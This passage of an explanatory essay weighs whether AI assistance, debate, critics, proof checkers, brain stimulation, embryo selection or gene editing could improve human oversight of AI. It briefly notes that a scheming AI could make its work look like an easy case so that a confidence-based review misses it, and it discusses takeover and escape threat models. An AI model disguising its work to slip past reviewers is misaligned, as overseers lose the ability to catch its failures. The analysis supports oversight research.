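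The method also depends on the AI rater's confidence being low when it is likely to be wrong, because no human sees a sentence that it gets wrong with high confidence. This is tolerable for unintentional factual errors, but an AI system trying to get something past its overseers would have a strong incentive to make its work look like an easy case.

### When AI help makes people worse

Jain and colleagues also compared nine kinds of AI assistance with no assistance, using a separate group of about 72 raters for each. Some raters saw only the AI's search results or the quotations it had selected from them. Others also saw its reasoning, verdict or confidence.

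When the AI was right, raters who saw its reasoning and verdicts were 84–86% accurate, against 71.3% for unaided raters. But they did significantly worse than unaided raters when the AI was wrong, so the assistance produced no clear improvement overall. They relied too much on the AI even though the instructions warned that it might be mistaken.

Showing raters only search results and quotations worked better. Accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences the AI would have judged correctly, and it did not fall on the others (64.0%, compared with 61.5% unaided). This was the only form of assistance that significantly improved accuracy overall. Without a verdict to agree with, the raters apparently used the evidence to make up their own minds.

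But looking things up doesn't always protect people from an AI's mistakes. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told participants that an AI model was right most of the time but not always. In one experiment, participants read long answers by a version of GPT-4, checked them online, and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones. In the other experiment, people who first read arguments for both possible answers did better on questions the model had got wrong, but not better overall.

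Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier, more encouraging experiment in which people working with an AI model outperformed both the model alone and people working alone. Much of their success may have come from answering when they knew the answer and otherwise accepting the model's answer. That strategy improves on the model alone only as long as people can correctly answer some questions the model gets wrong.

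Recchia and colleagues summarise a meta-analysis of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, which found that people and AI together did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. When the AI was better alone, the combination usually did worse than the AI. The reviewer with a d′ of 1.5 shows how this can happen. Suppose an AI system answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 900 right. If the reviewer wrongly overrides 1% of the correct answers (a 1% false-alarm rate), they spoil 9 and fix 20 of the 100 mistakes, a net gain of 11. At a 5% false-alarm rate, they spoil 45 and fix 44. Now suppose the system improves and gets 990 right. Even at a 1% false-alarm rate, the reviewer spoils about 10 answers and fixes 2, so the review makes the results worse.

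*Beyond AI advice* (2026), which models advice-taking with signal detection theory, finds that people should accept advice more readily when the AI is more accurate than they are. This would be a poor rule for an overseer whose job is to catch rare and serious failures, because an overseer who always defers to the AI scores well on average but catches none of those failures.

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) reports the related problem that AI recommendations can change how much evidence people demand before deciding, even when their overall accuracy looks the same. An accuracy score can stay the same when reviewers miss more dangers but raise fewer false alarms, although a missed danger may do far more harm than a false alarm. An organisation that tests AI assistance on its reviewers should therefore count misses and false alarms separately.

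Collecting the human and AI judgments separately avoids some of this, and *Beyond AI advice* finds that combining independent judgments can improve accuracy. A simple version is to accept the answer when a person and an AI system agree, and ask a second person when they don't. If each is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the procedure is right

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.32 × 0.8 ≈ 90%

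of the time, where 0.32 is how often the first two disagree. Real mistakes overlap, so the benefit would be smaller.

### AI critics and debate

An AI critic looks for faults in another system's work and reports them to a person. It is especially useful because it reads things people skip. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI-written reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. Several praised the AI reviewers for examining the code behind a paper. One said that a human reviewer wouldn't have opened the code, and that if the AI was right, the paper's core data were wrong.

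An AI critic can greatly increase coverage, but the difficulty is that somebody still has to work out whether each criticism is true. Another scientist thought a criticism looked correct but had not read all the code, and some checked the AI's criticism by asking another AI program. Jain and colleagues mention that OpenAI's CriticGPT found more faults than individual people, but people working with it did not outperform the critic alone.

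Debate is meant to make that judgment easier by having two AI systems argue for opposite answers. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report the largest benefit for human judges in recent work, in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They asked non-experts about ten little-known technologies, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half the judges started with a false belief about the topic. Each judge chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 with three short turns each, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%.

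A single AI adviser that argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise did not improve accuracy, which was 51.3% before its advice and 48.8% after. Panels of judges with weighted votes did best, and their accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

The improvement is large, but the final accuracy is low, since guessing would give 50%. The percentages fit 38 and then 53 correct answers out of 92. If the sample was 92, the 95% confidence interval for the final accuracy runs from about 48% to 68%, so the debate may have done little more than undo the judges' false beliefs. The comparison with the adviser also favors debate, since a real adviser would not usually argue for the wrong answer half the time. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) makes a similar criticism of such comparisons and tests critics that are free to agree with an answer.

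*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a smaller benefit among judges who started from a higher accuracy. Debates about COVID-19 claims raised human judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, and helped people with mainstream and sceptical views about equally. If true and false claims were equally common and the judges had no bias towards either answer, d′ rose from 0.67 to 1.05. That increase of 0.38 is nearly twice the gain from a drug with an effect of 0.4 in the detection example.

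Earlier debate experiments had mixed results. Carro and colleagues explain that debate tended to help when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. When everyone had the same information, it often did no better than having the judge answer the question without a debate. A company also can't safely replace the human judges with cheaper AI ones. In their tests, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant.

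### More reviewers and more time

A second reviewer helps most when the two notice different things. Suppose two people with a d′ of 1.5 read all 100,000 items and average how suspicious they find each one. If their errors are independent, their combined d′ is

1.5 × √2 ≈ 2.12

and together they catch 42 bad items, with false alarms still at 1%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the combined d′ is only 1.73 and they catch 28, about the same as one reviewer with a gain of 0.4.

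Real reviewers often make the same mistakes. In Jain and colleagues' first experiment, individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote with five or six ratings per sentence was right 80.6% of the time. If five raters' mistakes had been independent, the majority would have been right about 90% of the time. Presumably some sentences misled nearly everyone. Adding more raters of the same kind or giving them all the same drug would not fix these shared mistakes.

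When most items go unread, a second reviewer should usually read new items instead of checking the first reviewer's. In the 5% example, if two people's errors half overlap and they read the same 5,000 items, they catch 1.4 bad ones between them, compared with 2 if they read different items.

Different specialists can also pool partial knowledge. A heart specialist may be unable to name a patient's illness but certain that it isn't heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) shows how to estimate an AI system's accuracy from judgments like this. In the simplest case, each question has K possible answers and an expert rules out one wrong answer, which is equally likely to be any of them. If m is the share of questions on which the AI gives the answer that the expert has ruled out, then

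accuracy = 1 − (K − 1) × m

With four options and a match on 5% of questions, the AI's accuracy is about 85%. Overseers can learn this rate even though no expert knew the full answer to any question, but they still don't know which of the remaining answers are wrong. The rate may be enough for a release decision.

More time helps reviewers who are rushing, as Faas and colleagues' participants were. In practice, stimulants seem to make people take more time, since those who took them in the knapsack and chess experiments spent longer on each problem. A manager can also give reviewers more time by assigning them fewer items. Neither approach helps much once a reviewer has understood as much as they can.

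### Proof checkers

For some work, a computer can do all the checking. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from fixed logical rules, and the part that makes this decision is small enough for experts to examine closely. Human readers get tired and bored, and no drug could make them nearly as reliable as a proof checker, which is no more likely to miss an error in a proof with a million steps than in one with ten.

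Programmers can use the same method to prove that software meets a written specification. The human work is then to get the specification right, which may be hard. Suppose a company asks for a program that sorts a list and specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that specification. The company also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

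An overseer who reads one page of specification instead of 10,000 lines of code has a much better chance of noticing a fault like that. The job needs an hour of careful judgment and hardly any vigilance. But the method works only when people can state precisely what they want. They can do this for a sorting program and sometimes for a whole operating system, but nobody can write a complete specification for good medical advice or a sound research plan.

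### Could enhancement add to other help?

Enhancement adds more when reviewers already have other help, because the two effects multiply. If a reviewer reads a random 5% of items, a gain of 0.4 adds about a third of a bad item to the catch. If the reviewer has the filter described above, the same gain raises the catch from 10 bad items to 13. An organisation should therefore install the filter before it tries to enhance its reviewers.

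Enhancement may help less when AI already does most of the work. In Jain and colleagues' best combination, people decided 280 of the 1,918 sentences and got about 43 wrong. If an enhancement prevented a tenth of those mistakes, the combination's total would fall from 167 mistakes to about 163.

Reducing over-reliance could be more valuable, since over-reliance limits the benefit of several kinds of AI help. Jain and colleagues note that it often reflects a reasonable trade-off, because checking takes effort and the AI is usually right. If stimulants make people more willing to make an effort, as Kay and colleagues' brain scans suggest, people might check more. But checking more is useful only if people look in the right places, and the knapsack volunteers worked harder without finding better answers. Modafinil may also make tired people overestimate their own performance, which would be unlikely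 to make them look for help or doubt a verdict they have already accepted.

A cheaper approach is to have people record their own answer before they see the AI's, which Jain and colleagues list among the methods that can reduce over-reliance. A small experiment by Bahner and colleagues also gives some support for training in which people experience an automated system's failures. Both approaches directly target the decision to accept or reject advice, whereas a stimulant would affect that decision only by changing how alert or persistent the person is.

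The benefits of better reviewers and better assistance may not add together either. Between the first and last rounds of Jain and colleagues' study, unaided raters' accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.7%, probably through practice, though weaker raters may also have dropped out. By then, the web evidence that had helped earlier raters no longer made a significant difference. Showing raters the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them significantly less accurate than unaided raters. A company that improved its reviewers by any method, including a drug, would have to retest its AI assistance on them.

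## Could brain stimulation, embryo selection or gene editing give larger gains in time?

These methods probably won't give larger gains within the next 20 years. An overseer could use brain stimulation today, but its average benefit is small and may not extend beyond the tasks a person practises. Choosing among embryos could raise a child's IQ by about 5 points, but the child would need two decades to grow up. Gene editing could in theory do far more, but nobody yet knows how to make enough edits safely in an embryo or an adult.

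### Brain stimulation

Much of the research on healthy people uses transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS). A small device passes a current of 1 or 2 milliamps between electrodes on the scalp, usually for 10 to 30 minutes. The current is too weak to make nerve cells fire, but it may make them more or less likely to fire. A related method, transcranial alternating current stimulation (tACS), repeatedly reverses the current to try to strengthen one of the brain's own rhythms. Researchers studying working memory often choose the theta rhythm (4 to 8 cycles a second) because it grows stronger when people hold things in mind.

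Nobody has found a reliable dose of transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS). In *Towards optimized methodological parameters for maximizing the behavioral effects*, Santander, Leslie and colleagues (2024) describe evidence that 1 milliamp can make motor nerve cells less excitable while 2 milliamps makes them more excitable, and that the effect of 1 milliamp can reverse after 13 minutes. They analysed 721 effects of tDCS from 106 reports on healthy young adults to find out which settings work best. Results varied widely, and hardly any setting gave a consistent advantage.

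*Transcranial direct current stimulation combined with cognitive training for working memory* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the newest pooled estimate for working memory. It combines 23 randomised trials in which healthy adults did mental training with either real or sham tDCS. Real stimulation improved working memory by an extra 0.19 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.32). The effect was 0.42 on the tasks people had practised, but only 0.13 on other working memory tasks, which was not statistically significant (−0.04 to 0.30).

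If stimulation does make practice more effective, a company would do best to use it while reviewers practise on real work, such as finding planted bugs. The trials used laboratory tasks, so they can't show whether this would work.

The average also conceals large differences. Wang and colleagues estimate that the true effect varies between outcomes with a variance of 0.318, which is a standard deviation of 0.56. About 95% of true effects would then lie in the range

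0.19 ± 1.96 × 0.56, or about −0.9 to 1.3

so stimulation may make people worse at some tasks. The trials were not very rigorous either. Of the 40 sets of results that the researchers graded for risk of bias, only one earned the best grade.

Larger and stricter trials have been less encouraging. In one trial cited by Wang and colleagues, 379 older adults received 12 weeks of training with real or sham tDCS. Scores improved across the whole group, but stimulation made no significant difference. *Training-induced cognitive coupling*, a triple-blind trial from 2026, found that neither tDCS nor tACS added any benefit to ten training sessions for healthy older adults, and only the sham group improved significantly on a test of attention. *TDCS over PPC or DLPFC does not improve visual working memory capacity* (Jiang, Jones and von Bastian, 2024) tried to repeat a prominent experiment in which tDCS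 had increased how much people could hold in visual memory. The preregistered study tested 48 people, compared with 20 in the original, and found no benefit.

Alternating current looks better only if missing studies are ignored. *Effect of theta-transcranial alternating current stimulation on working memory performance* (Hou, Mao and Zhang, 2025) combined 21 studies and found an effect of 0.41, about as large as methylphenidate's effect on sustained attention. Correcting for publication bias reduced it to 0.08, which was not statistically significant (−0.05 to 0.22). The researchers still conclude that theta stimulation enhances working memory, which their corrected figure does not support. The correction can be too large, as in the stimulant research, but *No effects of the theta-frequency transcranial electrical stimulation for recall, attention control* (2024) also found no reliable benefit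 on three working memory tasks in a fairly large sample.

*A meta-analysis showing improved cognitive performance in healthy young adults* (Lee, Lee and Kang, 2023) found small benefits across 56 tACS studies. But few tACS researchers commit to a hypothesis in advance, which makes it easy to report whichever results look best. According to Scientific American, 98 of the 102 studies in another meta-analysis had no registered plan.

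A third method, random noise stimulation, varies the current's frequency unpredictably. *Differing effectiveness of transcranial random noise stimulation and transcranial direct current stimulation* (2024) describes a double-blind trial in which 120 healthy adults did a demanding n-back task. Those who received random noise stimulation became significantly better at telling matches from non-matches while the current was on. This is one of the stronger positive results, but it needs replication. Edwards, Ruhde and colleagues couldn't reproduce an earlier finding that the method helps people see motion (*No facilitatory effects of transcranial random noise stimulation on motion processing*, 2025).

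The evidence on vigilance, the ability most relevant to monitoring, is just as mixed. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (2025) lists many studies in which tDCS had no effect on the detection of rare signals and several in which it helped. Small trials and selective publication could produce such mixed results even if the average effect were zero. Overseers can already buy tDCS devices, but so far they have little reason to.

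### Choosing among embryos

In embryo selection, a laboratory reads DNA from a few cells of each embryo. Thousands of genetic variants each have a tiny effect on IQ, and a polygenic score sums these effects to predict how an embryo would compare with its siblings.

The expected gain from choosing the embryo with the highest score is

gain = i × r × s

where i is how far the best of n embryos lies above their average, in standard deviations, r is the correlation between the score and IQ among siblings, and s is the standard deviation of IQ among siblings.

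IQ has a standard deviation of 15 in the population. Siblings' IQs have a correlation of roughly 0.5, so about half the variance lies within families, and s is 15 × √0.5 ≈ 10.6 points. The best of ten random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. If r is 0.3, then

gain = 1.54 × 0.3 × 10.6 ≈ 4.9 points

A score that predicted perfectly would give 16 points, so parents choosing among ten embryos would get less than a third of the possible gain. Creating more embryos adds little. *How to Make Superbabies*, by Denecke and Korpan (2025), whose company researches embryo editing, models slightly larger gains than the formula gives with r at 0.3. Its figures fit a correlation of nearly 0.4.

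| Embryos | Advantage of the best, in standard deviations | Gain with r = 0.3, in IQ points | Gain in Denecke and Korpan's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 4.9 | 6 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 8.0 | 10.5 |
| 500 | 3.04 | 9.7 | 12 |

The correlation has to be measured between siblings, because among unrelated people scores predict IQ partly by reflecting differences in their homes. Parents who pass on variants linked to education may also own more books, for example, but all of a couple's embryos would grow up in the same home. *Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs for intelligence* reports that scores predict up to 11% of the variance in cognitive ability among unrelated people, a correlation of 0.33, and that these family effects are especially strong for cognitive and educational traits.

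*Within-family validation of a new polygenic predictor of general cognitive ability* describes what seems to be the strongest predictor with a published test in siblings. Among unrelated people in UK Biobank, a large British health study, it correlated at 0.41 with scores on a short reasoning test. In 4,642 pairs of siblings, the association was about 88% as strong, or 0.36. At that strength, selecting among ten embryos would give a gain of 5.8 points.

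The developers of this predictor argue that the true figure is higher, because a short test measures intelligence imprecisely and so understates the predictor's link with it. After correcting for this, they estimate a within-family association of 0.45, which implies a gain of 7.3 points. The correction is reasonable in principle, but its size depends on how unreliable the short test is. The predictor is part of a commercial product, and the developers keep its exact formula secret. It retained about two thirds of its effect in African Americans, so the gain of 5.8 points would shrink to about 3.8 for them.

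Companies advertise bigger numbers. Nucleus Genomics projects a difference of 14.3 IQ points among ten embryos, according to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*. If this is the gap between the highest and the lowest, selecting the best embryo would gain only about 7 points over the average embryo that parents can expect without selection. Even that gain requires a correlation of about 0.44, close to the most favourable estimate above.

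Critics consider embryo selection for IQ premature. Porneso (2026), in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do*, reports that professional organisations have begun to object but that scientists are divided. Karavani and colleagues (2019) estimated that selecting among ten embryos would gain only about 2.5 IQ points, though they used an older and weaker genetic score. Parents may also give up some of the gain to avoid disease, since the embryo with the highest IQ score will often not be the one with the lowest disease risk. CBS News reports in *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* that Nucleus screens for about 2,000 hereditary diseases.

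The simple formula also assumes that the chosen embryo becomes a baby. Many don't, and the parents then have to try the embryo with the next-highest score. If each embryo has a 50% chance of leading to a birth, the parents are in effect choosing the best of about five embryos instead of ten, and the expected gain falls from 4.9 points to about 3.6. Many couples, especially older ones, also have fewer than ten embryos.

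Even if the top-ranked embryo survives, the child would have a higher IQ than a randomly chosen sibling only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. An average gain of 5 points is a third of a standard deviation, about the same size as the larger drug effects in rested adults. The gain would last for life, but it would not make people far more capable overseers.

### Repeated selection and heritable editing

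Parents who select an embryo can choose only among gene combinations that arise by chance. Iterated embryo selection would improve these combinations over repeated rounds. Scientists would take stem cells from the best embryos, turn them into eggs and sperm, combine these to make new embryos, and select again. This would fit several generations of selection into a fraction of the time a person takes to grow up. *Iterated embryo selection*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, credits Carl Shulman with describing the method in its current form in 2009, and says it could theoretically raise a trait by several standard deviations.

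Six rounds of embryo selection at 5 IQ points each would add 30 points, or two standard deviations. The total would probably be lower, because each round uses up some of the genetic variation and the genetic score becomes less reliable as embryos become less genetically similar to the people in the original data. The method also depends on making healthy human eggs and sperm from stem cells. Researchers have done this in mice, but nobody has had a child this way.

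Heritable editing would change DNA directly, and later generations would inherit the changes. In Denecke and Korpan's model, 500 edits would raise IQ by about 50 points, an average of a tenth of a point per edit, while choosing the best of 500 embryos would raise it by 12. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem* promotes research on such methods as a way to produce more intelligent people who might be able to make advanced AI safe.

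Current techniques can make far fewer than 500 edits. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first babies born from edited embryos, which he had injected with the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Denecke and Korpan think this approach allows perhaps five edits. Too much of the editing material kills a cell, and the cell's repair machinery works at a limited speed. Edits made after the first cell division also reach only some of the body's cells, so a sample from the embryo no longer shows which edits the other cells carry. At the average gain per edit, five edits would add half a point.

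The proposed solution is to edit stem cells first and turn them into an embryo later. Scientists could make a few edits, grow copies of the cell, read their DNA, discard the damaged ones and repeat. But embryonic stem cells normally lose the ability to form a complete organism once they grow in a dish. Denecke and Korpan hope to solve this with a method from a 2023 paper by Sergiy Velychko and colleagues, who changed one building block of a protein used to make stem cells and obtained cells better able to form a complete organism. The change appeared to work across mammals, but Denecke and Korpan acknowledge that success in primates is still uncertain.

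In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Benson-Tilsen (2024) identifies a closely related problem as the main bottleneck. Chemical marks on DNA control which genes are active, and an embryo needs the right pattern of marks to develop normally. Nobody fully understands what that pattern should be or how to restore it in a cell that has spent months in a laboratory.

Suppose scientists solved this. Benson-Tilsen's estimate of the gain uses the same reasoning as embryo selection. A score that explains 12% of the variance in IQ has a correlation with IQ of more than a third. If scientists could build a genome 10 standard deviations above average on that score, the expected IQ gain would be

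10 × 1/3 ≈ 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points

This is less than half of Benson-Tilsen's goal of creating many people 7 standard deviations above average. Only about one person in a trillion would reach that level naturally. If average parents had children with such genomes, and the remaining variation still followed a bell curve, roughly one child in 20,000 would reach that level. Better scores would improve those odds.

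The bigger doubt is whether the variants' effects still add up so far outside the normal human range. Researchers estimate each variant's effect in people with ordinary mixtures of genes, and hundreds of changes together might interact in ways those data can't reveal. Denecke and Korpan reply that breeders have made chickens about 40 standard deviations heavier than their wild ancestors, mostly by combining existing variants. This is good evidence that large changes are possible, but breeders had many generations to discard failures, and modern broiler chickens are unhealthy. Denecke and Korpan themselves advise against going much beyond the natural human range at first.

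Editing also requires better knowledge than selection does of which genetic variants affect IQ. Variants that lie close together on a chromosome are usually inherited together, so a variant with no effect on IQ can still predict it by being near one that raises it. An embryo selected for the first variant will usually carry the second as well, but editing in only the first would not raise IQ.

Small risks also add up over many edits. If each edit had a 1% chance of causing a harmful unintended change, the chance of making 500 edits without any such change would be 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1%, so the plan depends on checking cells and discarding those with harmful changes. DNA tests can find unwanted changes, but they can't show how an unfamiliar combination of intended ones will affect a person at 40, and the child can't consent to that risk.

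The law is another obstacle. Embryo selection for predicted IQ is legal in the United States, but British clinics are not allowed to offer it. Heritable editing faces much tighter limits. Since 2015 the US Congress has barred the FDA, through a condition on its funding, from considering trials that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. EU law forbids gene therapy trials that alter DNA that participants could pass on to their children. A Chinese court sent He Jiankui, who created the first gene-edited babies, to prison for three years. A country could change its rules, but probably not before researchers had much better evidence of safety.

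### Editing an adult's brain

Editing genes in adults' brains would avoid the wait for children to grow up. Denecke and Korpan (2023) argued that this might significantly raise an adult's intelligence. In their proposal, viruses or tiny particles of fat would carry CRISPR editors into the brain to change many IQ-linked variants in a large share of the nerve cells. An experienced safety researcher could volunteer, give informed consent and return to work.

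The first difficulty is getting gene editors to enough of an adult brain's roughly 86 billion nerve cells, which sit behind the skull and a barrier that keeps out most large molecules in the blood. The immune system may attack whatever carries the editors, especially after repeated doses. Editors can also damage DNA, and scientists can't discard badly edited cells throughout a living brain as they can when working with stem cells.

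Even perfectly delivered edits might do little for adults, because some variants affect intelligence by shaping the brain as it grows. If a variant changes how nerve cells connect before birth, adding it at age 40 won't rewire them. In a study of 1.1 million people, Lee and colleagues (2018) linked years of schooling both to genes involved in brain development and to genes that help nerve cells communicate. Editing the second group could plausibly still help an adult, but nobody knows how much of the total genetic effect those genes account for.

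A rough calculation shows how quickly the benefit could shrink. Suppose a set of edits would add 50 points in an embryo, 30% of that effect comes from genes that still matter in adulthood, and the editors reach half the relevant cells. If the benefit is proportional to both, the gain is

50 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 7.5 points

The 30% and the half are invented figures. Benson-Tilsen suggests an optimistic ceiling of two or three standard deviations, without a detailed calculation. In the earlier detection example, a gain of two standard deviations would raise the number of bad items the reviewer catches from 20 to 57, if it carried over fully to the task. No experiment has yet shown that gene editing can make a healthy adult more intelligent.

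Such experiments would be slow. Benson-Tilsen's *FAQ* (2026) points out that a volunteer might need months or years to develop new ways of thinking after treatment. Researchers would also have to separate real improvement from the effects of practice at the tests. They could check safety in animals, but no animal test of intelligence carries over well to people. Benson-Tilsen therefore expects adult methods to take decades as well, unless someone funds them on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

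Benson-Tilsen favours heritable methods and gives one good reason why they need less trial and error. The population already provides data on which genes are associated with high intelligence, whereas nobody has comparable data on changing adult brains. But this data helps only with choosing the genes. Researchers would still have to find out whether children with hundreds of edits were healthy, which would take longer than any adult trial.

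### When overseers could benefit

The table gives the earliest date at which each method could help someone doing oversight. The dates allow time for a child to grow up, but not to earn a degree or gain experience on the job.

| Method | Possible gain | Basis for the estimate | Earliest benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain stimulation | 0 to 0.2 standard deviations in working memory | Trials in healthy adults | Now |
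| Embryo selection | About 5 IQ points, or a third of a standard deviation | Calculation from sibling data | 2047 |
| Iterated selection or heritable editing | Two to three standard deviations, perhaps more | Models only | About 20 years after the first birth |
| Adult gene editing | Unknown, with an optimistic ceiling of two to three standard deviations | Informed guesswork | Unknown |

A child conceived now and born in 2027 will turn 20 in 2047. If that child became a safety researcher, a doctorate would probably delay their first important work until the early 2050s. Heritable editing would take longer. If scientists solved the stem cell problems by 2035 and the first children were born in 2036, those children would turn 20 in 2056.

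### Will advanced AI come too soon?

The *FAQ* concedes its critics' main point, that heritable methods will be almost useless for making artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe if it arrives within 15 years. Benson-Tilsen uses "AGI" to mean a system that can reason flexibly about new problems and improve itself, and that would probably take over the world soon after its creation.

Benson-Tilsen replies that nobody should be very confident of such an early date, for instance more than 80% sure that AGI will come within 15 years. On this view, today's systems got most of their abilities by absorbing what people had already worked out and written down. They need far more examples than people do to learn something new, and they are worse at forming useful new concepts. AI speeds up coding, but Benson-Tilsen thinks the most important research depends on ideas rather than code.

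The claim about copying is harder to defend now that AI has helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, whose answers no one had written down. A reader who commented on the *FAQ* explained that in reinforcement learning, a system tries a task repeatedly and receives a score, so it can acquire skills that the people who set the task never had. The same reader thought very fast self-improvement might still be many years away, because each round of learning requires building a new model. So rapid progress makes a long wait less likely but doesn't rule it out.

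A simple model shows how much depends on the odds. If AGI has the same chance h of arriving in each year, the probability that it has not arrived after t years is

(1 − h)^t

If AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each year, there is a 36% chance that it won't have arrived after 20 years. That falls to 12% if the yearly chance is 10%, and to only about 1% if it is 20%. So a child born in 2027 could still grow up before AGI arrives under fairly short timelines, but not under very short ones.

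Benson-Tilsen uses the same model to argue that speeding up the research is worthwhile even if success is a long way off. Suppose the work makes the world safe after 40 years instead of 50. This helps if AGI would have arrived in between, and the probability of that is

0.95⁴⁰ − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 5%

or about 1% if the yearly chance of AGI is 10%. Benson-Tilsen considers even one percentage point very valuable when the danger is human extinction.

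These figures are upper limits, because they assume that the enhanced people would certainly succeed and that AGI would certainly be disastrous without them. If enhanced researchers had a one in five chance of making AGI safe, the 5% would become 1%. The model also assumes that the yearly chance of AGI arriving never rises. If AI research keeps accelerating, AGI is likely to come sooner, so it is less likely to arrive between the 40th and 50th years.

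Benson-Tilsen also argues that governments might pause AI development. A pause achieves little unless people use it to find a lasting solution, and on this view more intelligent people are one of the few plausible ways to find one. Having them start work a year sooner would help as much as extending the pause by a year. But a five-year pause would be far too short, because embryo selection would take at least 20 years, and gene editing would take those 20 plus however long it takes to solve the stem cell problems.

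## Would much smarter researchers make advanced AI safer?

More intelligent researchers would probably make faster progress on AI safety, but it is much less certain that they could solve the whole problem. The argument that they could solve it assumes that greater intelligence would make them better at spotting their own mistakes, and that AI companies would stop work for decades to give them time.

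Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this argument in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page on the companion site to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book is about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at almost every kind of thinking. They believe that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone, because its makers couldn't get it to pursue aims that are good for people. Researchers call this the alignment problem. The case for enhancement has four premises:

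1. Making superintelligence safe is beyond present researchers.
2. People somewhat more intelligent than Einstein could recognise their own errors well enough to succeed.
3. Enhanced people would keep ordinary human motives.
4. They would have enough time.

Yudkowsky and Soares call the plan very uncertain, but recommend it as the most promising of several options that deserve more money. The plan is unnecessary if the alignment problem is easier than they think. If the problem is as hard as they think, the plan also needs the other three premises to hold. If those premises were independent and each had an even chance of being true, all three would hold only one time in eight.

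### Is the problem beyond present researchers?

Yudkowsky and Soares think the alignment problem has a solution but that people are nowhere near it. They point out that many researchers hope AI will do the work for them, which suggests that those researchers don't feel able to do it themselves. Their site adds that in seventy years scientists have made only a little progress toward understanding intelligence well enough to design it. *IABIED paradigm confusion and overconfidence* quotes and disputes that passage. In the *FAQ* discussed in the last section, Benson-Tilsen compares solving alignment to ancient Greeks trying to reach the moon within 15 years.

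On this view, the solution also has to work the first time. Engineers usually learn from failures, but if a superintelligence escaped control, its makers would not get another attempt.

According to *IABIED Book Review*, informed critics of the book most dispute its claim about how difficult alignment is. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is among those who disagree. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that companies can build AI safely, that the right choices can make the risks very small, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

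Seventy years of slow progress on AI safety is weaker evidence than it sounds, because for most of that time very few people worked on the problem and they had no powerful AI systems to study. Progress with today's models doesn't settle the question either, because a method that works on a system people can still check may fail on one they can't.

Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, takes a position between the two in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Lifland doubts that researchers are within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence. That is a much weaker claim than saying they could never work it out. If ordinary researchers could solve the problem in 30 years, giving them that time would matter more than having smarter researchers.

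### Would they recognise their own errors?

Yudkowsky and Soares compare today's researchers to the alchemists, who kept believing they were about to turn lead into gold and couldn't tell that they didn't know how.

It would take a very large improvement to escape this trap. Suppose one proposal in 100 would really make a superintelligence safe, and a research team accepts 90% of the sound proposals and 5% of the unsound ones. The chance that a proposal is sound, given that the team has accepted it, is

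(0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 15%

To raise this to 90%, the team would have to cut the share of unsound proposals it accepts to about 0.1%, a fiftyfold improvement. Even then, one accepted proposal in ten would fail, which is a terrible risk if failure means extinction. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why being somewhat better at judging ideas might not be enough.

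Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people one or two steps beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann would meet the necessary standard. Such people might notice when they were rationalising and stop expecting clever ideas to work when they don't. Yudkowsky and Soares cite Einstein as an example of what rare minds can do, because he found general relativity by thinking hard about slight evidence, long before satellite clocks confirmed it.

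The full history of general relativity is less encouraging. In 1913 Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann published an earlier version that was wrong. Einstein, one of the most intelligent people who ever lived, defended it for about two years, and for much of that time he thought it was right. He even argued that equations of the kind he finally adopted were unacceptable. The early version accounted for only 18 of the about 43 arcseconds per century of unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit. Einstein found the mistake himself, and it harmed nobody because nobody had built anything with the theory.

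More able people tend to achieve more in science, even when everyone in the comparison is very able. In *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity*, Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2008) followed 1,586 people who had scored in the top 1% for mathematical ability by age 13. Over 25 years later, among people with the same level of degree, those with higher early scores were more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication. This is good evidence that enhanced researchers would produce more useful work, but it doesn't show that they would know when a piece of work was wrong.

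Forecasting is closer to the skill the argument depends on, because a good forecaster has to know how confident to be. In the tournaments described earlier, people who scored higher on reasoning tests made more accurate forecasts. But *Superforecasting* (Tetlock and Gardner, 2015) reports that the top forecasters scored above only about 80% of the population on tests of intelligence and knowledge, while the ordinary volunteers scored above about 70%. A commitment to revising one's beliefs and improving predicted reaching the top group about three times as strongly as intelligence did.

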